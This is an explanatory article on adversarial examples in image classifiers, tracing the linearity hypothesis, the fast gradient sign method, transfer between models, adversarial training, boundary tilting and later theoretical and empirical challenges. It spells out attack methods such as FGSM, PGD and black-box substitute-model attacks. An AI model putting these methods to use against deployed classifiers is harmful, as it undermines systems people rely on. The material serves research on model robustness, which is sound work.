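# The linearity hypothesis of adversarial examples and its later challengers

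## Adversarial examples and the linear explanation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would not. In the standard case, an attacker alters each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Other kinds of input and model are also vulnerable. In an early example listed by the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups fooled the linear classifiers inside spam filters in 2004. Deep-learning researchers took up the problem after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the image-recognition networks of the day.

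Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) found no fully accepted explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, and five years later Gorton and Lewis (2025) still saw no consensus in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. One of the oldest detailed explanations is the linearity hypothesis, the claim that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks respond almost linearly to their high-dimensional inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still credits them as the first to do so. If the hypothesis is right, the remedy is a less linear model, but building one may not help if the cause is something else.

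### Classifiers, budgets and gradients

A neural network classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. From that list, the network computes a score for every class, and a function called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the label, and that probability is the network's confidence. The decision boundary is the set of points in input space where the label switches from one class to another.

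Training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label y of an input x. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) formulate an attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker keeps the weights fixed and searches for the small change to x that raises the loss most.

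A perturbation usually counts as small if it stays within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the max norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value, and the attacker may change every pixel. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. Both norms are easy to compute, but neither measures how noticeable a change is to people.

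The attacker's main tool is the input gradient, the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, can also compute this one in a single pass through the network. The attacker needs access to the weights to do this, a setting that *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) calls the white-box scenario. In the black-box scenario, the attacker can only send inputs to the system and observe its outputs.

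### The 2013 finding and the idea of pockets

Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They did not limit the perturbation's size in advance. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it by running L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, on a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searching over the weighting.

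The attack worked on every image tested, in every network. AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, labelled a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while much fainter adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy to zero.

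The perturbations also fooled networks they were not built against, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network with the same architecture on each. Examples built against one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time. When they scaled the perturbations up by about two thirds, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

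The paper offers a possible explanation for why a network that classifies new images well can fail on inputs very close to them. It describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit. It compares them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but have zero probability of turning up in a random draw. Adversarial inputs might likewise sit near almost every test image and almost never appear in a test set. The paper acknowledges that how often such inputs occur was not deeply understood.

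They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply from one layer to the next, so a tiny change in the input could in principle become a large change in the output. But a high upper bound does not prove that any input reaches it. The slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, call the idea "not very persuasive" because a bound for the whole input space reveals little about one neighbourhood. David Choi, a member of the audience, wondered whether high dimension alone might be responsible, since most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, and so most points might lie close to some decision boundary.

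The 2013 paper calls a network's output a highly nonlinear function of its input, but it does not quite state that this nonlinearity creates the pockets of adversarial examples. Others drew that conclusion, and by the end of 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that the speculated cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little model averaging and too little regularisation (constraints used in training to stop a model from fitting noise).

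One result in the 2013 paper already fitted this badly, because removing the nonlinearity made almost no difference. On MNIST, a lightly regularised linear classifier with no hidden layers failed at an average distortion of 0.062, while two networks with two hidden layers each failed at 0.058 and 0.065.

### The dot-product argument

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore began with linear models. A linear classifier computes its score for a class as a dot product: it multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results,

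w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input. The new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

so the perturbation shifts the score by exactly w·η, whatever the image. Under a max-norm budget each ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, and the attacker can choose each one separately. The product wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore

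η = ε sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces every weight with +1 or −1. (To lower the score, the attacker flips all the signs.) Each input number now adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the total shift is

w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

The budget ε limits the change to each pixel value regardless of how many there are, whereas the shift grows in proportion to n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three channels has n = 150,528 input numbers. If the average weight is m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, although no input number has changed by more than 0.007.

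Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography"; steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture. The perturbation is faint at every pixel, but it aligns with the weights across the whole image, and a linear model responds to that alignment even when other patterns in the image are much stronger. They also argue that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if the camera or file format would have discarded the difference between them. Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, for example, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range.

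### From linear models to the fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a linear function. Close to a given input, though, calculus supplies a linear approximation to its loss:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓJ is the input gradient. The first term on the right does not depend on η, and the remaining term is a dot product in which the gradient has taken the place of the weights w. The same reasoning then gives the best perturbation within the budget:

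η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, changing every input coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of the input gradient. It requires one pass of backpropagation, whereas the L-BFGS search had to run a full optimisation for each image.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the formula is exact and gives the most damaging perturbation for a given ε. The 2014 paper reports that such a model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the same images after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

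The linear explanation applies to a deep network only if the network's linear approximation remains good at a distance of ε. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" conjectures that it does, and that modern networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", because engineers chose their parts for linearity to make training easier. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes a positive input through unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that input space divides into regions and the whole network is one linear function inside each region. The paper puts the LSTM, a unit for processing sequences, in the same class. Even the older sigmoid units, whose response is an S-shaped curve, are tuned to operate mostly on the nearly straight middle stretch,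 because the gradient almost vanishes on the flat parts and leaves the training algorithm with almost no signal.

### What the experiments found

If the conjecture holds, a crude one-step attack should be enough to fool a network. The best-known picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows such an attack working on GoogLeNet, a large network for ImageNet photographs. The network labels the original photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007 it labels the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow later points out in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for a general audience, that this change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image printed in the paper.

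The measurements come from smaller datasets: MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
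| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The perturbation budgets are not comparable across datasets. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range of an MNIST pixel and is plainly visible. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that this is acceptable because MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to images whose pixel values had already been rescaled in preprocessing.

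Two of the rows test rival ideas. The first is that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, so averaging over many networks should cancel them out. But an ensemble of twelve did no better than a single network, and it still erred on 87.9% of the examples when the attack used the gradient of only one member. The second is that a model that has learned what digits look like in general will classify distorted ones correctly. The generative model erred on 0.88% of clean digits but on nearly all the adversarial ones.

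The radial basis function (RBF) network is the only strongly nonlinear model in the table. An RBF unit responds strongly to inputs near a central point and weakly to those far from it, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing as an input moves further in the unit's direction. The RBF network still misclassified more than half the adversarial digits, so the paper's term "resistant" overstates its robustness. Unlike the other models, it had very low confidence in its errors, averaging 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. A system that rejected low-confidence answers would have caught these errors but missed most of the maxout network's.

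The most direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets came from a plot in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". The paper moves one image of a 4 step by step in the FGSM direction and plots the maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples filled a continuous stretch, at least along that line. Goodfellow shows a similar plot for a photograph of a car. Each plot covers a single image, so they cannot establish how straight such paths are in general.

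### Why the examples transfer

The linear account was meant above all to explain transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one model also fool others. If adversarial examples sat in tiny pockets created by each network's own irregularities, there would be no reason to expect two networks to share them. On the linear account, a perturbation works if it is large enough and has a positive dot product with the gradient, so the exact point hardly matters. A great many perturbations meet that condition for several models at once.

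Different models also often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To explain this, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" makes the bolder proposal that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, since otherwise it could not generalise, so the directions that fool it are stable too.

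To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear, and to a shallow RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network both got one wrong, they chose the same digit 54.3% of the time.

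The gap is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the RBF figure is itself high. A model that spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. The authors concluded that the RBF network must have a strong linear component. The figure could also have a cause outside the models, such as some digits being easier to mistake for certain others, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The paper's overall conclusion is that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not account for all of it.

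Whichever explanation is correct, an attacker without access to a system can train a substitute model, generate adversarial examples against it, and use them on the real target.

### Training on FGSM examples

The linear account does not imply that deep networks are beyond repair. A linear model cannot hold its output constant around each training image and still give different outputs to different images. A network with a hidden layer can, if the layer is large enough, though ordinary training gives it no reason to. Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current weights, supplies the reason. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version of it, but the L-BFGS search was too slow for extensive experiments. With FGSM the attack became cheap enough to repeat at every training step. The new objective gave equal weight to the loss on the clean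 image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had little effect, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The adversarially trained network was still badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes. The 17.9% error is also for a single-step attack only. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger test, which takes many small gradient steps and returns to within the perturbation budget after each.

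Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean digits. It reduced the error of the original network, with 240 units per layer, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer, improved more, from 1.14% without adversarial training to an average of 0.782% over five runs with it. The usual summary, a fall from 0.94% to about 0.78%, compares the smaller network without adversarial training to the larger one with it.

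Logistic regression shows what this kind of training does. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where the label y is +1 or −1 and b is a constant. The worst perturbation lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Adversarial training therefore minimises

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But weight decay always applies its penalty, while here the penalty fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin. In trials on maxout networks, even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε that worked well for adversarial training, left the network with over 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train normally but brought no benefit.

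### Four separable claims

The linear explanation caught on quickly. Two years later, Tanay and Griffin (2016) called it "currently generally accepted" in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, though they were trying to replace it. The linear explanation contains at least four claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

One claim is that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to produce adversarial examples. This claim rests on the dot-product argument and on the linear classifiers that FGSM fooled. The dot-product argument gives the size of the shift in the score, but whether that shift changes the label also depends on how far the score was from the decision boundary to begin with. Tanay and Griffin object on this point.

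The argument also depends on trained networks being linear enough for it to apply. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) describes this requirement as approximate linearity "over large regions of the input space". The success of FGSM is only indirect evidence for it, since a step along the gradient can raise the loss even where the loss curves substantially along the way. A direct check would examine the network between an image and its adversarial counterpart, as *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later did.

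The claim about transfer goes further than either of these because it concerns what different networks have in common. Two networks could each be close to linear around a given image and still have gradients that point in unrelated directions. The proposal that all of them approximate the same linear classifier therefore needs separate evidence, which in 2014 was the comparison between the softmax and RBF models.

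Finally, Goodfellow and colleagues inferred a trade-off between ease of training and robustness: "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They based this on their attempts to train deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its own training data. They therefore proposed developing better optimisation methods that could train more nonlinear models. This proposal makes sense only if greater nonlinearity brings robustness, but Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, pointed to later evidence that less linear classifiers are no more robust.

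## Are networks linear enough, and is linearity sufficient?

In the dot-product argument, a perturbation of size ε shifts a linear classifier's score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n. Tanay and Griffin object that the score, w·x, also grows with n. They argue that if an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant, so a large image is no easier to attack than a small one.

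They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They trained one classifier on images of the usual 28 by 28 pixels and another on images enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, with faint random noise added to both sets. Each classifier had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. But the large images have 51 times as many pixels, so the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the perturbations were equally visible.

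Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. To push a black-sided image to the boundary along the weight vector, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, at which point a person would also hesitate between the two classes. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are not sufficient for adversarial examples.

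### When the shift outgrows the score

The objection is correct for these images, but it does not hold for all data. Take the colour image with 150,528 input numbers, weights of magnitude 0.01 and a shift of 10.5. Suppose that each input number varies independently from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Some pixels then raise the score while others lower it, and most of these contributions cancel. Around its average, the score typically varies by only

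0.25 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.97.

The attacker's contributions all have the same sign, so they do not cancel, and the shift is about eleven times the typical score. For a pixel standard deviation of σ, the ratio of the shift to the typical score is (ε/σ)√n, which grows with the size of the image.

If the extra pixels only repeat the old ones, however, the ratio between the score and the shift stays fixed, because copying every pixel k times multiplies both by k. Interpolation comes close to copying, and the right half of each black-or-white image is 5,000 copies of a single number. Photographs fall between the two extremes because their neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical.

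*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that for many standard architectures before training, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows as the square root of the input dimension, as in the case of independent pixels. This norm determines how large a shift FGSM can cause in a nearly linear network.

The dot-product argument therefore has to assume that the images of the two classes lie close together along the weight vector w. The L2 distance from an image x to a linear boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where b is the classifier's constant term. If the classes lie far apart along w, this distance is large and the classifier is safe from small perturbations, however many inputs it has.

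### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin use boundary tilting to explain why training would produce a weight vector along which the classes lie close together. In their account, the decision boundary leans towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

Their point of comparison is the nearest-centroid classifier. It averages the training images of each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at the midpoint and at a right angle. For any other linear classifier, the deviation angle δ is the angle between its weight vector and that line. If D is the distance between the two averages and the boundary still passes through the midpoint, each average lies at a distance of

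(D/2) cos δ

from the boundary. As δ approaches a right angle, this distance shrinks to zero.

Such a classifier can still be accurate. Suppose its weight vector is tilted by an angle θ from the original direction towards some direction z. The score is then cos θ times the image's position along the original direction plus sin θ times its position along z. If the data hardly vary along z, the second term is nearly the same for every image and affects few labels. But the factor cos θ shrinks the first term, which brings every image closer to the boundary, so an attacker can cross it with a short step along z. Random noise in a high-dimensional space rarely points along z, which fits the 2013 finding that noise does much less harm than adversarial perturbations.

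For normally distributed data with variance v along the original direction and v_z along z, tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the following share of the labels:

(1/π) [arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₁)].

In Tanay and Griffin's example, v is 1, v_z is 10⁻⁶, and the boundary's tilt increases from 10% to 90% of a right angle. Only 0.2% of the labels change, but the typical distance to the boundary falls to about 16% of its original value. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a very poor guide to how close the boundary is.

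To see whether training produces such tilts, they trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. With the strongest regularisation, the deviation angle was 4.8% of a right angle, so the SVM was almost a nearest-centroid classifier, and its adversarial perturbations looked roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. With the weakest, the angle was 92% of a right angle. At that angle, a boundary through the midpoint between the class averages would be about an eighth as far from each average as an untilted one. The weight vector looked like random noise, much like the perturbations that fool deep networks. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With less regularisation, the SVM fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new digits.

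Tanay and Griffin concluded that strong adversarial examples in linear classifiers are a symptom of overfitting. They suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, which better regularisation might fix. But in one of their own experiments, they rescaled the images before training, giving equal variance either to every pixel or to every direction in the data (PCA whitening), and tuned the regularisation for accuracy. Test error fell to 1.2% and 1.5% respectively, while the deviation angles rose to 95% and practically 100% of a right angle. Rescaling magnifies the directions in which the data hardly vary, and the boundary tilts along them. These classifiers were more accurate on new digits but also far more fragile, so strong tilting does not require poor generalisation.

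The mathematics of tilting applies only to linear classifiers, and its extension to deep networks is a hypothesis. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) provides some evidence for it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of shape, so that they would know the data manifold exactly. This is the low-dimensional surface in pixel space on which realistic images are assumed to lie. They then attacked a convolutional network with PGD and looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, as tilting predicts.

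Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples that tilting does not explain. By changing the variables that generate an image instead of its pixels, they fooled the network while staying on the manifold. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters whose manifold they had to approximate, one such change removed the tail of an 8. The researchers regard these examples, which were harder to find, as ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them improved accuracy on new images. More training data also made networks generalise better but did not affect robustness to ordinary adversarial examples. That counts against overfitting as the main cause in deep networks, since more data should reduce overfitting.

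### How straight are trained networks?

The linear explanation also requires a deep network to be close to linear between an image and its adversarial counterpart. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur checked this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm follows a given line through the layers of a ReLU network and records where each unit switches on or off, to find every point on the line where the network passes from one linear piece to the next.

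Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line between an image and its FGSM counterpart crosses many of the network's linear pieces, so the two do not lie in the same piece. The line also tends to cross more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of measurements on normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. They concluded that adversarial examples are associated with unusually nonlinear directions, and that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

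A ReLU network can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many of its linear pieces. Each time the path enters a new piece, one unit switches on or off, and the gradient changes only by that unit's contribution. In a random network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLUs, 100 switches would typically change the gradient by about 14% of its length. The FGSM argument depends on the slope staying roughly the same along the path, which is possible even across a hundred pieces.

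Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the pieces along the way. The average difference exceeded 250%. This is stronger evidence against the linearity hypothesis than the piece count, but it does not refute the hypothesis. The comparison covers the whole gradient, but only the component along the path affects the score there, and that component may vary less than the rest. A few images with very small initial gradients can also inflate an average of relative differences.

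Other evidence suggests that the gradient at the image still carries much of the relevant information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a close empirical relationship between the average size of a network's input gradients and its vulnerability, and concluded that an essential part of adversarial vulnerability is a first-order effect, meaning one that a linear approximation captures. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, which they treated as a way of weakening linearity. Under FGSM, weight decay clearly affected the networks' confidence but had no consistent effect on accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because weight decay makes the weights smaller, and a network with small weights can be just as linear as one with large weights.

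Measurements of the decision boundary are also mixed. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the direction in which the boundary was closest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the next closest direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between these. That contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets and agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that they fill broad regions. But the boundary also curved more within these adversarial subspaces than within random ones, which agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur.

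Both groups found that robust training makes networks closer to linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained with PGD or with DiffAI, a method that trains on guaranteed bounds on the network's output. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and flattened it. These results count against the proposal that networks need more nonlinearity to become robust. They don't contradict the dot-product argument itself, in which the damage depends on the size of the gradient, because a linear function with a small slope is robust. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, whether robustness leads to fewer pieces, or whether something else causes both.

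### Theorems about random networks

Mathematicians have proved that a version of the linear argument holds for networks with random weights, such as those at the start of training. In the usual setting, the network has a single output f(x), whose sign is the label. The input consists of d numbers of size around 1, so its Euclidean length is about √d. The standard scaling of the weights keeps both the output and the length of the gradient at around 1, however large d is.

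Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, sketch a proof that rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is small: |f(x)| ≤ a.
- The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Suppose the output is positive and the attacker moves a distance of 2a/C against the gradient. The slope along the way is always at least C − C/3 = 2C/3, so the output falls by at least

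(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

This is more than a, so the sign flips. Neither a nor C grows with d, so the step's length stays at about 1 while the input's length is √d. For an image with 150,528 input numbers, √d is about 388, so a step of length 1 is about 0.26% of the input's length. The attack succeeds even if the gradient changes by a third, so the proof does not require the network to be exactly linear.

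Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and the attacker follows the gradient in many tiny steps. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough for much wider networks with a single hidden layer. They describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis.

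Their analysis also shows how a ReLU network can be both jagged and nearly linear, depending on the scale. At distances much smaller than 1, the gradient can jump whenever a unit switches on or off. At distances comparable to √d, the function may be very complicated. In between, where the adversarial step lies, the jumps are small compared with the whole gradient, and the function is essentially linear. Bubeck and colleagues add that for ReLU networks of this kind, the attacker could even use a direction that depends only on the weights, so the same direction would work for different inputs.

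In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is vastly wider than another. They also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function and so has no adversarial examples.

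These proofs show that the network is almost linear in every direction around the input. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Andrea Montanari and Yuchen Wu showed that it is enough for the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, the direction in which the attacker moves. With this weaker condition, they could remove the upper limit on width and allow a broad class of activation functions, including some that are not smooth.

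Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single gradient step of constant length flips the output of a random convolutional network with at least 95% probability. Their theorem requires a fixed depth and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, though they conjecture that similar ideas would work there. It also requires every layer, including the input, to have enough channels relative to the logarithm of the number of positions, a condition that a photograph with three colour channels may not meet.

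*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples can exist without linearity. The proof uses the fact that, in a high-dimensional space of rotations, any set that fills a substantial share of the space comes close to almost every point. For activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), negating an input negates the output, so the positive and negative labels each cover about half of the rotated versions of an input. Almost every input therefore has a close neighbour with the opposite label. The result holds for any number of layers after a random convolutional first layer, whether or not the network is nearly linear. But the proof gives no method for finding the neighbour, whereas approximate linearity explains why a single gradient step can find one.

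### From random weights to trained ones

Since a random network has learned nothing from data, these theorems show that a network's output can be fragile without overfitting or misleading patterns in a training set. They also suggest that networks are normally fragile before training, and that training would have to remove this fragility. But a random network's outputs are neither correct nor incorrect, so an adversarial example in the theorems is only a nearby input that changes the output's sign. The same fragility matters much more in a network that has learned to recognise digits.

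Training can also break each of the three facts in Daniely and Mehalel's proof. It pushes the outputs for training images away from zero, so a step of length 1 may no longer be enough. It also changes the length of the gradient and may make the gradient less steady. Sotoudeh and Thakur's average difference of over 250% is far beyond the one-third that the proof allows. Montanari and Wu need approximate linearity only along the gradient, but trained networks tend to have more linear pieces along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Trained networks may still be vulnerable when the three facts fail, because those facts are sufficient for an attack but not necessary. However, the proof does not carry over directly to trained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues list whether such networks stay nearly linear as an open problem.

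A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that the distances to adversarial examples, at least, are similar in trained and random networks. They trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, after rescaling every image to a length of 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784). Gradient descent found adversarial examples for most of 1,000 images at a distance of a few units, compared with about one unit in the theory for random networks.

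Some theorems also cover trained networks, but only in simpler cases. Daniely credits Vardi and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues with proofs that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks. Montanari and Wu describe one such result for two-layer ReLU networks that classify their whole training set correctly. It applies when the number of training examples is at most about the square root of the input dimension. For MNIST, that limit would be about 28 examples, but the training set has 60,000.

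## The explanation from predictive but fragile features

The theorems about random networks involve no data, but Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that photographs contain patterns that people do not notice. These patterns predict the label, even on new images, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Training only for accuracy does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well, so the classifier uses both. An attacker can then change the classifier's output by altering the texture, even though the texture is a correct predictor in unaltered images.

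The formal definitions are for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

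E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0. It tends to point to the right class on ordinary images, but under attack it points to the wrong one on average. Which features count as robust therefore depends on the budget, which people choose to match what they regard as a negligible change.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network

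If adversarial examples arise partly from the data, then changing only the data should make a network more robust. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially. They treated the numbers in the layer before its output, which determine the predicted class, as the robust network's features. For each training image x, they picked another image at random, adjusted its pixels until its features nearly matched those of x, and gave it the label of x. Anything left over from the second image was unrelated to that label.

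They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and attacked it on normal test images. As a control, they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features. The budgets below are in the L2 norm.

| Training method | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
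| Adversarial | Original | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt from robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

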